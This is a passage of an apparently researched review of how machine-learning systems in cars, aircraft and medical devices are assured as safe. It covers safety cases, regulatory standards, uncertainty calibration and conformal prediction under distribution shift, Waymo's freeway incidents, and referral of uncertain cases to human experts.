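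The scoping stage determines which of the car's safety requirements the network must meet, allowing for other sensors and for people who may intervene. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly.

Engineers then translate this into requirements they can measure on a network. In Hawkins and colleagues' examples, the detector must place a feature within five pixels of its true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in any pose and across the expected range of light. Engineers can check these requirements by simulating a detector that meets them and seeing whether the car drives safely. An accuracy of 0.93 allows seven errors in 100, so it is acceptable only if the rest of the car can compensate for them.

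The data stage sets requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Suppose a network must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. A dataset will probably lack some of the 16,856 combinations, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Developers have to find such gaps and explain why they do not matter. Labels need the same care. Hawkins and colleagues cite a retinal network whose measured errors fell by 30% when specialists settled its labels by discussion instead of a majority vote.

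During the learning stage, developers record why they chose each design and test candidate networks on data kept out of training. For verification, a separate team uses another dataset, which the developers never see, and looks for realistic ways to make the network fail. The team may use tests, proofs or both. Hawkins and colleagues are sceptical of proofs about single images, because knowing that an answer stays the same under pixel changes below 0.06 reveals little about how the network performs in rain.

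In the last stage, deployment, engineers put the network into the car. They list the errors they expect, design the car to tolerate them, and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. If they assumed daylight, for example, the car could measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark. Developers repeat this stage for every update.

An example in the guidance shows why a safety case needs reviewers who try to find flaws in it. A detector is right in 80% of frames, and the car compensates by taking the majority answer over several frames. The guidance does not mention that this assumes errors are independent between frames. With five frames, the majority would be right 94% of the time if errors were independent, but only 80% if whatever caused a miss in one frame, such as a dark coat, caused it in all five.

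AMLAS covers only the network and assumes that the requirements set at the vehicle level are correct. It also leaves developers to argue for themselves that the test equipment matches the real car and that the mathematical model used in a proof matches the real network. A completed set of templates could therefore look thorough even though some of its least certain claims have little support.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. SMIRK ran in a simulator under a narrow set of conditions. This is good evidence that a team can complete the AMLAS method, but not that a car using SMIRK would be safe on a real road.

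### Waymo's approach

Waymo described its method for building a safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. The company looks for hazards in the vehicle's architecture (such as a failed sensor), its driving behaviour, and the daily operation of the service. It sets acceptance criteria for these hazards, collects evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads, and separately reviews how credible the argument and the evidence are. It updates the case as it gains experience operating the fleet.

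Waymo's framework is broader than AMLAS. A car may detect every object correctly and still stop just past a freeway entrance. A safety case for its perception network could miss that hazard, but one for the whole service should include it. The paper describes the framework but not all the evidence behind it. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers, but they cannot check most of the argument the company uses to approve a new release.

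### Standards for vehicles

Conventional vehicle safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken wire. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault because the system does not perform well enough, such as a working detector missing a pedestrian in a dark coat. To follow it, developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specific to AI, including how to manage datasets and build a safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard.

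UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many hazards and weaknesses that the safety case has to address, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to detect when a claim in the safety case may be false. For example, if the safety case allows the pedestrian detector one miss in 100 at dusk and the fleet records three in 100, the developer has to reconsider the claim even if nobody has been hurt.

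All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The UN's June 2026 rules for driverless vehicles rely on safety cases. As more regulators do the same, the documents may matter more, because manufacturers will need an accepted way to write a safety case.

### Proposed rules for aviation

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this does not work for a neural network because its behaviour comes from weights that no requirement specifies. The paper's argument that networks also break the standard's assumption of determinism is less convincing, because a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. The difficulty is instead that nobody can identify the weights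 that implement a requirement such as "detect a runway". A new industry standard for aviation AI, ED-324, had a target date of December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act and cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. The rules are not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. The plan in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from pilot licensing to drones.

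According to the agency's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal requires developers to define the operational domain and show that their training, validation and test data represent it. They must also deal with uncertain outputs and with inputs from outside the domain. In service, operators must measure performance and detect deviations. Safety-related systems may not keep learning during operation, so any change to the network must go through a controlled update. This prevents day-to-day changes, but each update still weakens the evidence from the system's service record.

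The proposal builds on earlier EASA guidance, which is more technical. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that the guidance calls for measurable generalisation bounds, which limit how badly a network can perform on new data. For example, if a network is wrong on 1% of 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits its true error rate on images from the same source to 2.2%, with 95% confidence. The guidance also calls for evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operational domain, including rare cases. The paper argues, as Reluplex's developers do, that testing alone cannot provide this evidence, and turns to formal proof.

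On 3 June 2026 EASA released a further concept paper, a draft for comment with no legal force. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers what EASA (2026) calls "advanced automation", where the responsible person may be remote or absent. In a separate document for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

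The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted by Halldale, considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand how they process their inputs. Taken literally, that would exclude most large neural networks, however well they performed. EASA is less strict. It wants explanations suited to the situation and initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be.

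### Medical devices and planned changes

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes to a device in advance. In December 2024, the agency issued final guidance on plans for such changes to AI devices. Under this guidance, a plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

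Suppose a company wants to retrain its retinal screening software for a new camera. Its plan could require 95% confidence that sensitivity still exceeds 85%. Detecting 870 of 1,000 diseased patients would meet this condition, but detecting 87 of 100 would not, because the smaller sample leaves too much uncertainty about the true sensitivity. The plan also has to state what happens after a failed test, such as keeping the old version in service.

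Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 covers AI devices more generally. It recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant patient groups, and describe how they will monitor the device after release. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that does not follow it must persuade the agency in some other way.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, concluded from a trial programme for AI devices that guidance is needed on the limits of the changes such plans may include, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Limits matter because approving a plan that allowed any retraining would amount to approving a network that does not exist yet.

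### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only binding law here that applies across industries, but its duties for high-risk AI have not started. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of June that EU governments had given final approval to amendments to the Act. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company that follows drug regulation, the latest start dates are now 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. Cars and aircraft come under the Act mainly through their own sector's rules, so EASA is writing separate rules.

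The duties include risk management, representative data, human oversight, a declared level of accuracy and monitoring after sale. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for it in the original one. Inspectors still have to decide how to test all this. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Juergens, 2026) describes a laboratory that Germany's technical inspection associations (TÜV) have set up to work out how to recognise a trustworthy AI system.

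The table compares the main demands of these standards and rules.

| Document | Legal status | Uncertainty | Data coverage | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Show that the risk left by unknown situations is low enough | Test known hazardous situations and search for new ones | Watch for new hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Argue that the remaining risk from AI errors is acceptable | Specify and check datasets throughout their use | Monitor the AI system and reassess it |
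| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Address gaps in knowledge in the safety case | Justify the data for the intended domain | Track indicators linked to claims |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Deal with uncertain outputs and unfamiliar inputs | Represent the operational domain | Measure performance, control updates and allow no learning in service |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding; planned changes final, general guidance issued as a draft | Report confidence intervals for performance | Report results by patient group | Monitor performance and follow the approved change plan |
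| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, not yet applicable | Declare accuracy and how it was measured | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Monitor the system and reassess substantial unplanned changes |

None of these documents sets a numerical limit on calibration error or prescribes a method such as ensembles or conformal prediction. Developers can choose the method but must justify their choice. This flexibility is sensible while the methods are changing quickly, but it makes the outcome depend on how well the reviewer understands them. For example, a reviewer who accepts a low average calibration error as sufficient evidence could approve a detector that is badly overconfident at dusk.

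### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

Nancy Leveson, a well-known critic of safety cases, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. In traditional hazard analysis, by contrast, engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. Leveson also objects to writing the safety argument after the design is finished, when fixing a serious problem would be expensive.

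Her objection has a precedent. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

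A robotaxi company with a good record could easily make the same assumption. A team that has seen 80% fewer injury crashes may not search very hard for a fault in its latest release, especially if finding one would delay the launch.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the one for the Nimrod was badly done. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and written by people who know the aircraft, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. AMLAS addresses Leveson's objection about timing by building the argument during development, when engineers can still go back to the data or the requirements if a claim fails.

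Independent review is another common remedy, and UL 4600 requires it. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for supporting the work without checking it properly. Besides being formally independent, reviewers therefore need the time and expertise to find faults, access to the raw evidence, and no reason to fear losing the contract if they object.

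A more direct answer to confirmation bias is to require engineers to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose that confidence in a claim should grow as engineers identify and eliminate its defeaters. For the pedestrian detector, one engineer could have the sole task of listing ways the calibration images might be misleading. If the team lists 40 doubts and eliminates 36, everyone can see the four that remain.

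This changes what people look for, so it is a better reply to Leveson than independent review alone. However, eliminating 36 of 40 doubts does not make the claim 90% likely to be true. One of the remaining four might be enough to defeat the claim, and the most serious doubt may be missing from the list. *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examined several ways of calculating confidence in a safety case and showed that they could give implausible results.

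### Whether safety cases make systems safer

The evidence that safety cases improve safety is thin, and there appears to be no controlled comparison of similar systems developed with and without them. Britain's offshore oil industry has some of the longest experience with safety cases. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government made them compulsory for offshore installations. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so comparing accident rates before and after the reform would not isolate the effect of safety cases.

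Waymo's record has the same weakness as evidence that safety cases work. The company uses one, and its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it also has expensive sensors, detailed maps and years of experience. There is no otherwise identical fleet without a safety case to compare it with.

Studies of actual safety cases are less encouraging. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found faulty reasoning in several of them in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). This suggests that there are often good reasons not to be persuaded by a safety case, but outsiders could find the errors only because someone had written the argument down.

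Researchers could test the benefit more directly by planting known faults in a pedestrian detector and its test data, such as missing dusk scenes or duplicated images, and giving the system to many teams of engineers. Half the teams would write a safety case with an explicit search for defeaters, and the other half would spend the same number of hours on ordinary hazard analysis and testing. Comparing how many planted faults each group found would provide far better evidence than the current mixture of accident inquiries and expert opinion.

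## Whether uncertainty estimates hold when conditions change

The safety case for the pedestrian detector assumed that its calibration images came from the same source as those the car would encounter. When conditions change, that assumption fails and the test results no longer apply to the road the car is on. Defenders of uncertainty estimates say this is when a system needs them most. Gillis and Trappenberg make the usual argument that a network 95% confident in a wrong answer provides false assurance, whereas high stated uncertainty lets a person intervene. Critics reply that a network learns its confidence from the same data as its answers, so both can be wrong at the same time.

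The defenders and the critics predict different error rates among accepted answers when conditions change, so the quantity to measure is that rate before and after the change. Suppose a car acts on the detector's answer only if its confidence is at least 95%. By day the car accepts 900 of 1,000 answers, and 9 of those (1%) are wrong. At dusk the detector makes many more mistakes. If the defenders are right, its confidence falls too, so the car might accept only 400 answers, with 4 wrong (still 1%). If the critics are right, the car might still accept 850, with 100 wrong (about 12%).

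### Calibration on corrupted images

In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on images with blur, noise, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity. The methods included temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles. Accuracy and calibration generally worsened for every method as the corruption increased, though ensembles held up best. Good calibration on clean images did not reliably predict good calibration on corrupted ones.

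Temperature scaling performed much worse than the ensembles. It applies one correction, chosen on clean images, to every later image. For example, the correction might make average confidence match the network's 90% accuracy on clean images. If corruption then lowers accuracy to 60% but average confidence only to 80%, the network is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that newer image classifiers, especially non-convolutional ones, lost less calibration under distribution shift than older ones. This is evidence against the strongest form of the critics' position, since the weakness varies between networks. But it remains, and Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey still lists calibration under shift as an open research direction.

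Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee can also fail when conditions change, because it requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrated neural networks for 80% coverage on clean images, then changed the images' appearance and added noise. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The last column shows the average set size after recalibration on labelled images from the new conditions, which restored coverage to about 80%.

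| Noise level | Coverage with the old threshold | Average set size with the old threshold | Average set size after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 52% | 0.86 | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.83 | 5.06 |

At the highest noise level, prediction sets had to include about five of the ten classes to reach 80% coverage. With the old threshold, the sets became slightly smaller as coverage fell sharply. (The average set sizes are below one because some sets were empty.) A monitor that switched to a fallback when prediction sets grew would have given no warning.

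### Coverage during the pandemic

Tests with artificial noise may be a poor guide to how uncertainty estimates hold up under real changes. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment, with eight prediction tasks on business orders, including payment terms and shipping conditions. Lee trained models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on half the orders from February to July, and tested them on later orders. Lee averaged coverage over 50 training runs.

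| What the model predicted | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Average entropy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 84% | 12% | Fell |
| Payment terms | 91% | 14% | Fell |
| Shipping conditions | 93% | 22% | Fell |
| Shipping point | 91% | 73% | Rose |
| Plant | 92% | 81% | Rose |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95% | 84% | Not reported |
| Delivery terms, per order | 95% | 87% | Rose |
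| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | Rose slightly |

In the three worst cases, the models became more confident as their prediction sets stopped containing the right answer, which is the most extreme form of what critics predicted. Where the damage was moderate, entropy rose, as defenders would expect. Someone monitoring only entropy would therefore have worried about the moderately damaged models and missed the three worst.

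Standard tests for distribution shift, which compare new inputs with old ones, did no better. They detected a shift in all eight tasks, including the sales-office task, where coverage hardly changed. The strength of their signals had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage. A fallback triggered by these tests would have stopped the models that had failed, but also one that was still working.

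Lee also repeated the experiment on pre-pandemic data, training on 2018 and testing on late 2019. Coverage fell by at most two percentage points in any task, so the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Two of the worst models relied mainly on a sales document number that was almost always new in the test data and that a careful engineer might have left out. Reliance on this number cannot fully explain the collapse, because new orders also had new numbers before the pandemic, when coverage held.

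Most of Lee's models were boosted decision trees, which combine many simple rules, and the tasks were not safety-critical. But a small neural network did no better, losing between 24 and 82 percentage points of coverage on seven of the eight tasks. Lee found that heavy reliance on a single input was the one useful early warning for the tree models, but it did not reliably predict the neural network's failures. Two of the network's worst failures came on tasks where no single input dominated.

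### Sepsis alerts in a new hospital

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported that a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. The Michigan figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

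Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert threshold set within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, about two-thirds. Only 12% of the 6,971 stays with alerts involved sepsis. The model's predicted risks were also poorly calibrated.

Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert level can trade missed cases for false alarms, but the 63% does not depend on the alert level. A better objection is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving to a new hospital. The model was also simpler than a neural network, using a more basic statistical method. The study is still good evidence that hospitals cannot rely on a developer's figures for a risk score without checking them on their own patients.

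### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a network's confidence is unreliable in new conditions, a separate detector might recognise unfamiliar inputs. Researchers usually test such out-of-distribution detectors by mixing familiar images with images of classes absent from the network's training data. The usual score is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one.

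Results depend on how much the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of methods. On ImageNet, a strong method called ASH scored about 96% on clearly different images, such as textures and plants, but about 78% on images of new classes that resembled the familiar ones. These similar images are the greater danger on the road, because a car is more likely to meet an unusual vehicle that resembles a common one than a picture of pure texture.

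Larger training sets help networks detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) started from a network already trained on a much larger image collection. This raised the score from 85% to 96% on a standard test of detecting images that resemble the training data but belong to new classes. The larger collection may have contained similar objects, which would make the test images less unfamiliar. This matters less to a safety engineer, because it suggests that training on a wider range of images is a practical remedy.

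Detecting unfamiliar classes is a different task from detecting errors. A pedestrian in a dark coat belongs to a familiar class, so the detector may not flag the image even when the network misses the person. It may also flag fresh paint on a crossing that causes no errors. A high score for detecting unfamiliar classes therefore does not show how many dangerous errors the detector would catch at dusk.

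### What it takes to restore coverage

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in how often each kind of input occurs. Each calibration case x gets a weight w(x), the density of such inputs in the new conditions divided by their density in the old ones. The threshold is the smallest q for which the cases with scores up to q carry enough of the weight:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})} \ge 1-\alpha$$

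Suppose a calibration set has 900 daytime images and 100 dusk images, and the car will now do half its driving at dusk. Each dusk image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime image a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The threshold then reflects the new mixture, but because 100 images carry half the weight, it is only about as stable as a threshold computed from 360 unweighted images. If the calibration set had no dusk images, reweighting could not correct for the change.

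The method also requires that the probability of each answer for a given input stay the same. Siahkali and colleagues point out that this may not hold when sensing conditions change. If a dark blur was usually a hedge by day but is more often a person at dusk, reweighting the daytime blurs will not correct the threshold.

Another approach is to limit how much coverage a shift can destroy. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If d is the distance between the old and new distributions of conformal scores, independent cases satisfy

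$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha-d$$

This is because a score falling below the threshold is an event, and no event's probability can fall by more than d. Suppose 95% of November images come from the old distribution and 5% from any other. Then d is at most 0.05, and a method calibrated for 90% coverage still gives at least 85%. To guarantee 90%, engineers could calibrate for 95%, which would make the sets larger. If d could be 0.1 or more, the bound guarantees 90% coverage only for sets that contain every possible answer.

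Engineers rarely know d. To measure it on the scores, they need the true answers in the new conditions. They can measure it on the inputs alone, but the resulting bound may be too loose to use. In Lee's data, a classifier could tell old inputs from new ones more than 99.9% of the time, so the distance between the inputs was almost 1. The bound based on that distance allows coverage of zero in every task, including the one where coverage stayed at 99.9%.

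Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It changes the threshold after each prediction:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(m_t - \alpha)$$

Here m is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and η controls the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success lowers it by 0.005, so these changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

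Adding up the updates over T predictions gives the long-run guarantee:

$$\frac{\text{misses}}{T} = \alpha + \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta T}$$

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can move only slightly outside that range, because a threshold above every score produces no misses and then comes down. With these settings, the miss rate after 1,000 predictions must be within about 2.1 percentage points of 10%, no matter how conditions have changed.

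Coverage can meet its target on average and still be dangerously low for a period. In the earlier example, the detector's threshold was 0.30 by day and needed to be 0.96 at dusk. Each miss raises the threshold by 0.045, so it takes at least 15 misses to reach 0.96. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that long-run coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. They instead measure how far coverage is from the target at every step, and update the calibration set when they detect a drift. Their method keeps the total deviation close to the smallest possible for both sudden and gradual changes, but it assumes independent cases, and successive video frames depend on one another.

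Adaptive methods also need the true answer after each prediction. A car that predicts where another vehicle will be in one second can measure its actual position a second later. But if the car fails to detect a pedestrian, its system may never receive the true answer, and a clinic may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis.

Lee tried adaptive conformal inference on the pandemic data, and it raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points in the three worst tasks. For sales groups, however, the sets grew to between about 340 and 410 of the 459 possible answers. Such a set is arguably useless as a prediction, but it could still correctly signal that the model can no longer narrow down the answer, which is enough to trigger a fallback if one exists.

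The remaining remedies use new data. Zhou and colleagues need a small labelled sample from the new conditions but assume nothing about the kind of shift. They use part of the sample to train the second model, which predicts the main network's errors, and the rest to calibrate. Siahkali and colleagues need only unlabelled images. They use the classifier's own labels but replace them with random ones where it is uncertain, which raises the threshold. At the highest noise level, this increased coverage on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 78%, with an average of 4.8 classes per set, but coverage on handwritten digits reached only 53%.

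| Remedy | What engineers must know about the new conditions | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | How often each kind of input now occurs, and that each input's chance of each answer is unchanged | A less stable threshold |
| Total variation bound | A limit on how far the distribution has moved | Larger sets, and no useful guarantee after a large shift |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The true answer after each prediction | Misses while the threshold catches up, then larger sets |
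| Zhou and colleagues' method | The true answers for a small sample | Labelling, and no protection until it is done |
| Siahkali and colleagues' method | A sample of unlabelled inputs | Larger sets, and coverage that may still fall short |

Neither these remedies nor retraining protects the first pedestrian the car meets after an unforeseen change. Retraining may not be enough later either. When Lee retrained the three worst models every quarter, their coverage rose by 19, 16 and 2 percentage points but stayed far below 90%.

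### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones

A car can also drive somewhere it should not even when everything it encounters is familiar. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles.

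In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May events to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow down inside them. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures and provide more remote assistance. Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

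The problem came back, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the order followed repeated entries into active work zones and a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both commercial service and driverless testing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* adds that it will last until Waymo corrects the issues.

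Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo's low crash rates on city streets help little in judging this problem, because the human benchmark excludes freeways.

The recall report does not give the software's confidence at the time, so these events are not evidence for or against uncertainty estimates. They do show why detecting an unfamiliar input differs from recognising that the car has left its permitted conditions. Cones and closure signs are common objects, so a detector of unfamiliar images might not flag them, even when they mark a lane as closed to traffic. Conversely, a pedestrian in a carnival costume may look very unfamiliar on a street where the car is permitted to drive.

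The remedies also differ. More training images and better calibration may help with unfamiliar inputs. An operator can keep a car out of a planned closure by adding the closure to the map before the car sets off. Waymo made a similar change in another 2026 recall when, according to NHTSA, it updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service while it developed a full remedy. Neither step depends on the network's uncertainty estimates. If a car recognises a closed lane but gives priority to avoiding another hazard, better uncertainty estimates for the cones will not help, because the fault is in the choice of action.

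### A test both sides could accept

Most of the evidence so far comes from shifts in conditions that researchers chose themselves, often after seeing how the models behaved. A fairer test would register the shifts in advance, such as a first winter in a new city or a replacement camera. The developer would freeze the network and its uncertainty method, then file a prediction for each shift of the share of answers the system will reject and the error rate among those it accepts. An independent body would add shifts that the developer does not know about.

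The results could quickly distinguish between the two positions. If the developer predicts an error rate of 1% among accepted answers, 300 of them should contain about three errors. Thirty errors would be strong evidence for the critics. The network could keep its error rate low by refusing nearly every answer, so the developer would also have to meet the predicted refusal rate. Engineers also need to test permitted conditions separately by staging road closures and counting how many the car enters, whether or not its uncertainty rises.

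The harder problem is testing enough shifts. Even if a system passed on 20 out of 20, engineers could be 95% confident only that it would pass on at least 86% of such shifts, and only if the 20 were a random sample of those it will encounter. Raising the 86% to 95% would take 59 passes in a row. Fleets could collect that many examples of recurring changes, such as new cities, new cameras and the first snow of the year, but not of a change as rare as a pandemic, so a system's behaviour during one would remain largely untested.

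## Whether people can intervene in time

High uncertainty can trigger an automatic fallback, but many designs send doubtful cases to a person instead. Developers often present that person as the safeguard. According to Ryan, the company Kairós Aeroespacial wrote of its cockpit AI system, "The pilot remains the decision-maker."

Critics reply that people are bad at watching automation that rarely fails, and that they take the blame when it does. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

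### Which cases should go to a person

In selective prediction, a network answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and refers the other cases. A risk-coverage curve shows, for each threshold, the error rate among the cases the network answers (risk) and the share of cases it answers (coverage). For prediction sets, coverage instead means the share of sets that contain the truth.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports how the error rate varied with confidence for a language model tested on 1,218 prompts. The model was wrong on 7.3% of them. The error rate was 2.6% among the most confident 80% of answers and zero among the most confident 35%. A reviewer who checked only the least confident 20% would therefore have seen 64 of the 89 errors.

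Researchers usually trace the theory to C. K. Chow's work of 1970. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a referral costs c, the network should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. With a referral costing a twentieth as much as an error, the threshold is 95%. This rule treats the cost of a referral as fixed, although the person may also be wrong. Learning to defer takes the person's errors into account. If m(x) is the network's chance of being right on case x and h(x) is the person's, the case should go to the person only if

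$$h(x) - c > m(x)$$

Suppose either a network or a radiologist can read each of 1,000 scans, and referring a scan to the radiologist has no downside. The table groups the scans by the network's confidence. The last column gives the total errors if the radiologist reads the scans in that row's group and all lower-confidence groups, and the network reads the rest.

| Network's confidence | Scans | Network's errors | Radiologist's errors | Total errors |
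|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 40 | 25 | 59 |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 24 | 63 |
| High | 700 | 14 | 35 | 84 |

The network alone makes 74 errors and the radiologist alone makes 84. Referring the 100 low-confidence scans to the radiologist reduces the total to 59. Referring the medium group as well raises the total to 63, because the radiologist does slightly worse than the network on those scans, even though the network is less reliable there than on average. If the low-confidence scans are so hard that a tired radiologist gets 45 of them wrong, referring only those scans produces 79 errors, five more than the network alone.

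The same pattern appeared in the language-model study, where doubtful prompts went to a second, weaker model. Passing on 10% raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%, but passing on 50% lowered it to 87.7%.

Prediction sets can also determine which cases to refer to experts. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) used conformal prediction to do this without training a separate deferral model. Lowering the permitted error rate made the sets larger and sent more cases to experts. At intermediate settings, the model and experts together were more accurate than the model or the best expert alone.

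Methods that defer cases to a person need a good estimate of that person's accuracy, which can change. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover changes in expert behaviour. A radiologist who starts to trust the network, or who now sees only hard scans, may no longer perform as the deferral rule assumes.

### Screening and deferral in medicine

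The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for about 106,000 women. Interval cancers are those not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

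| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

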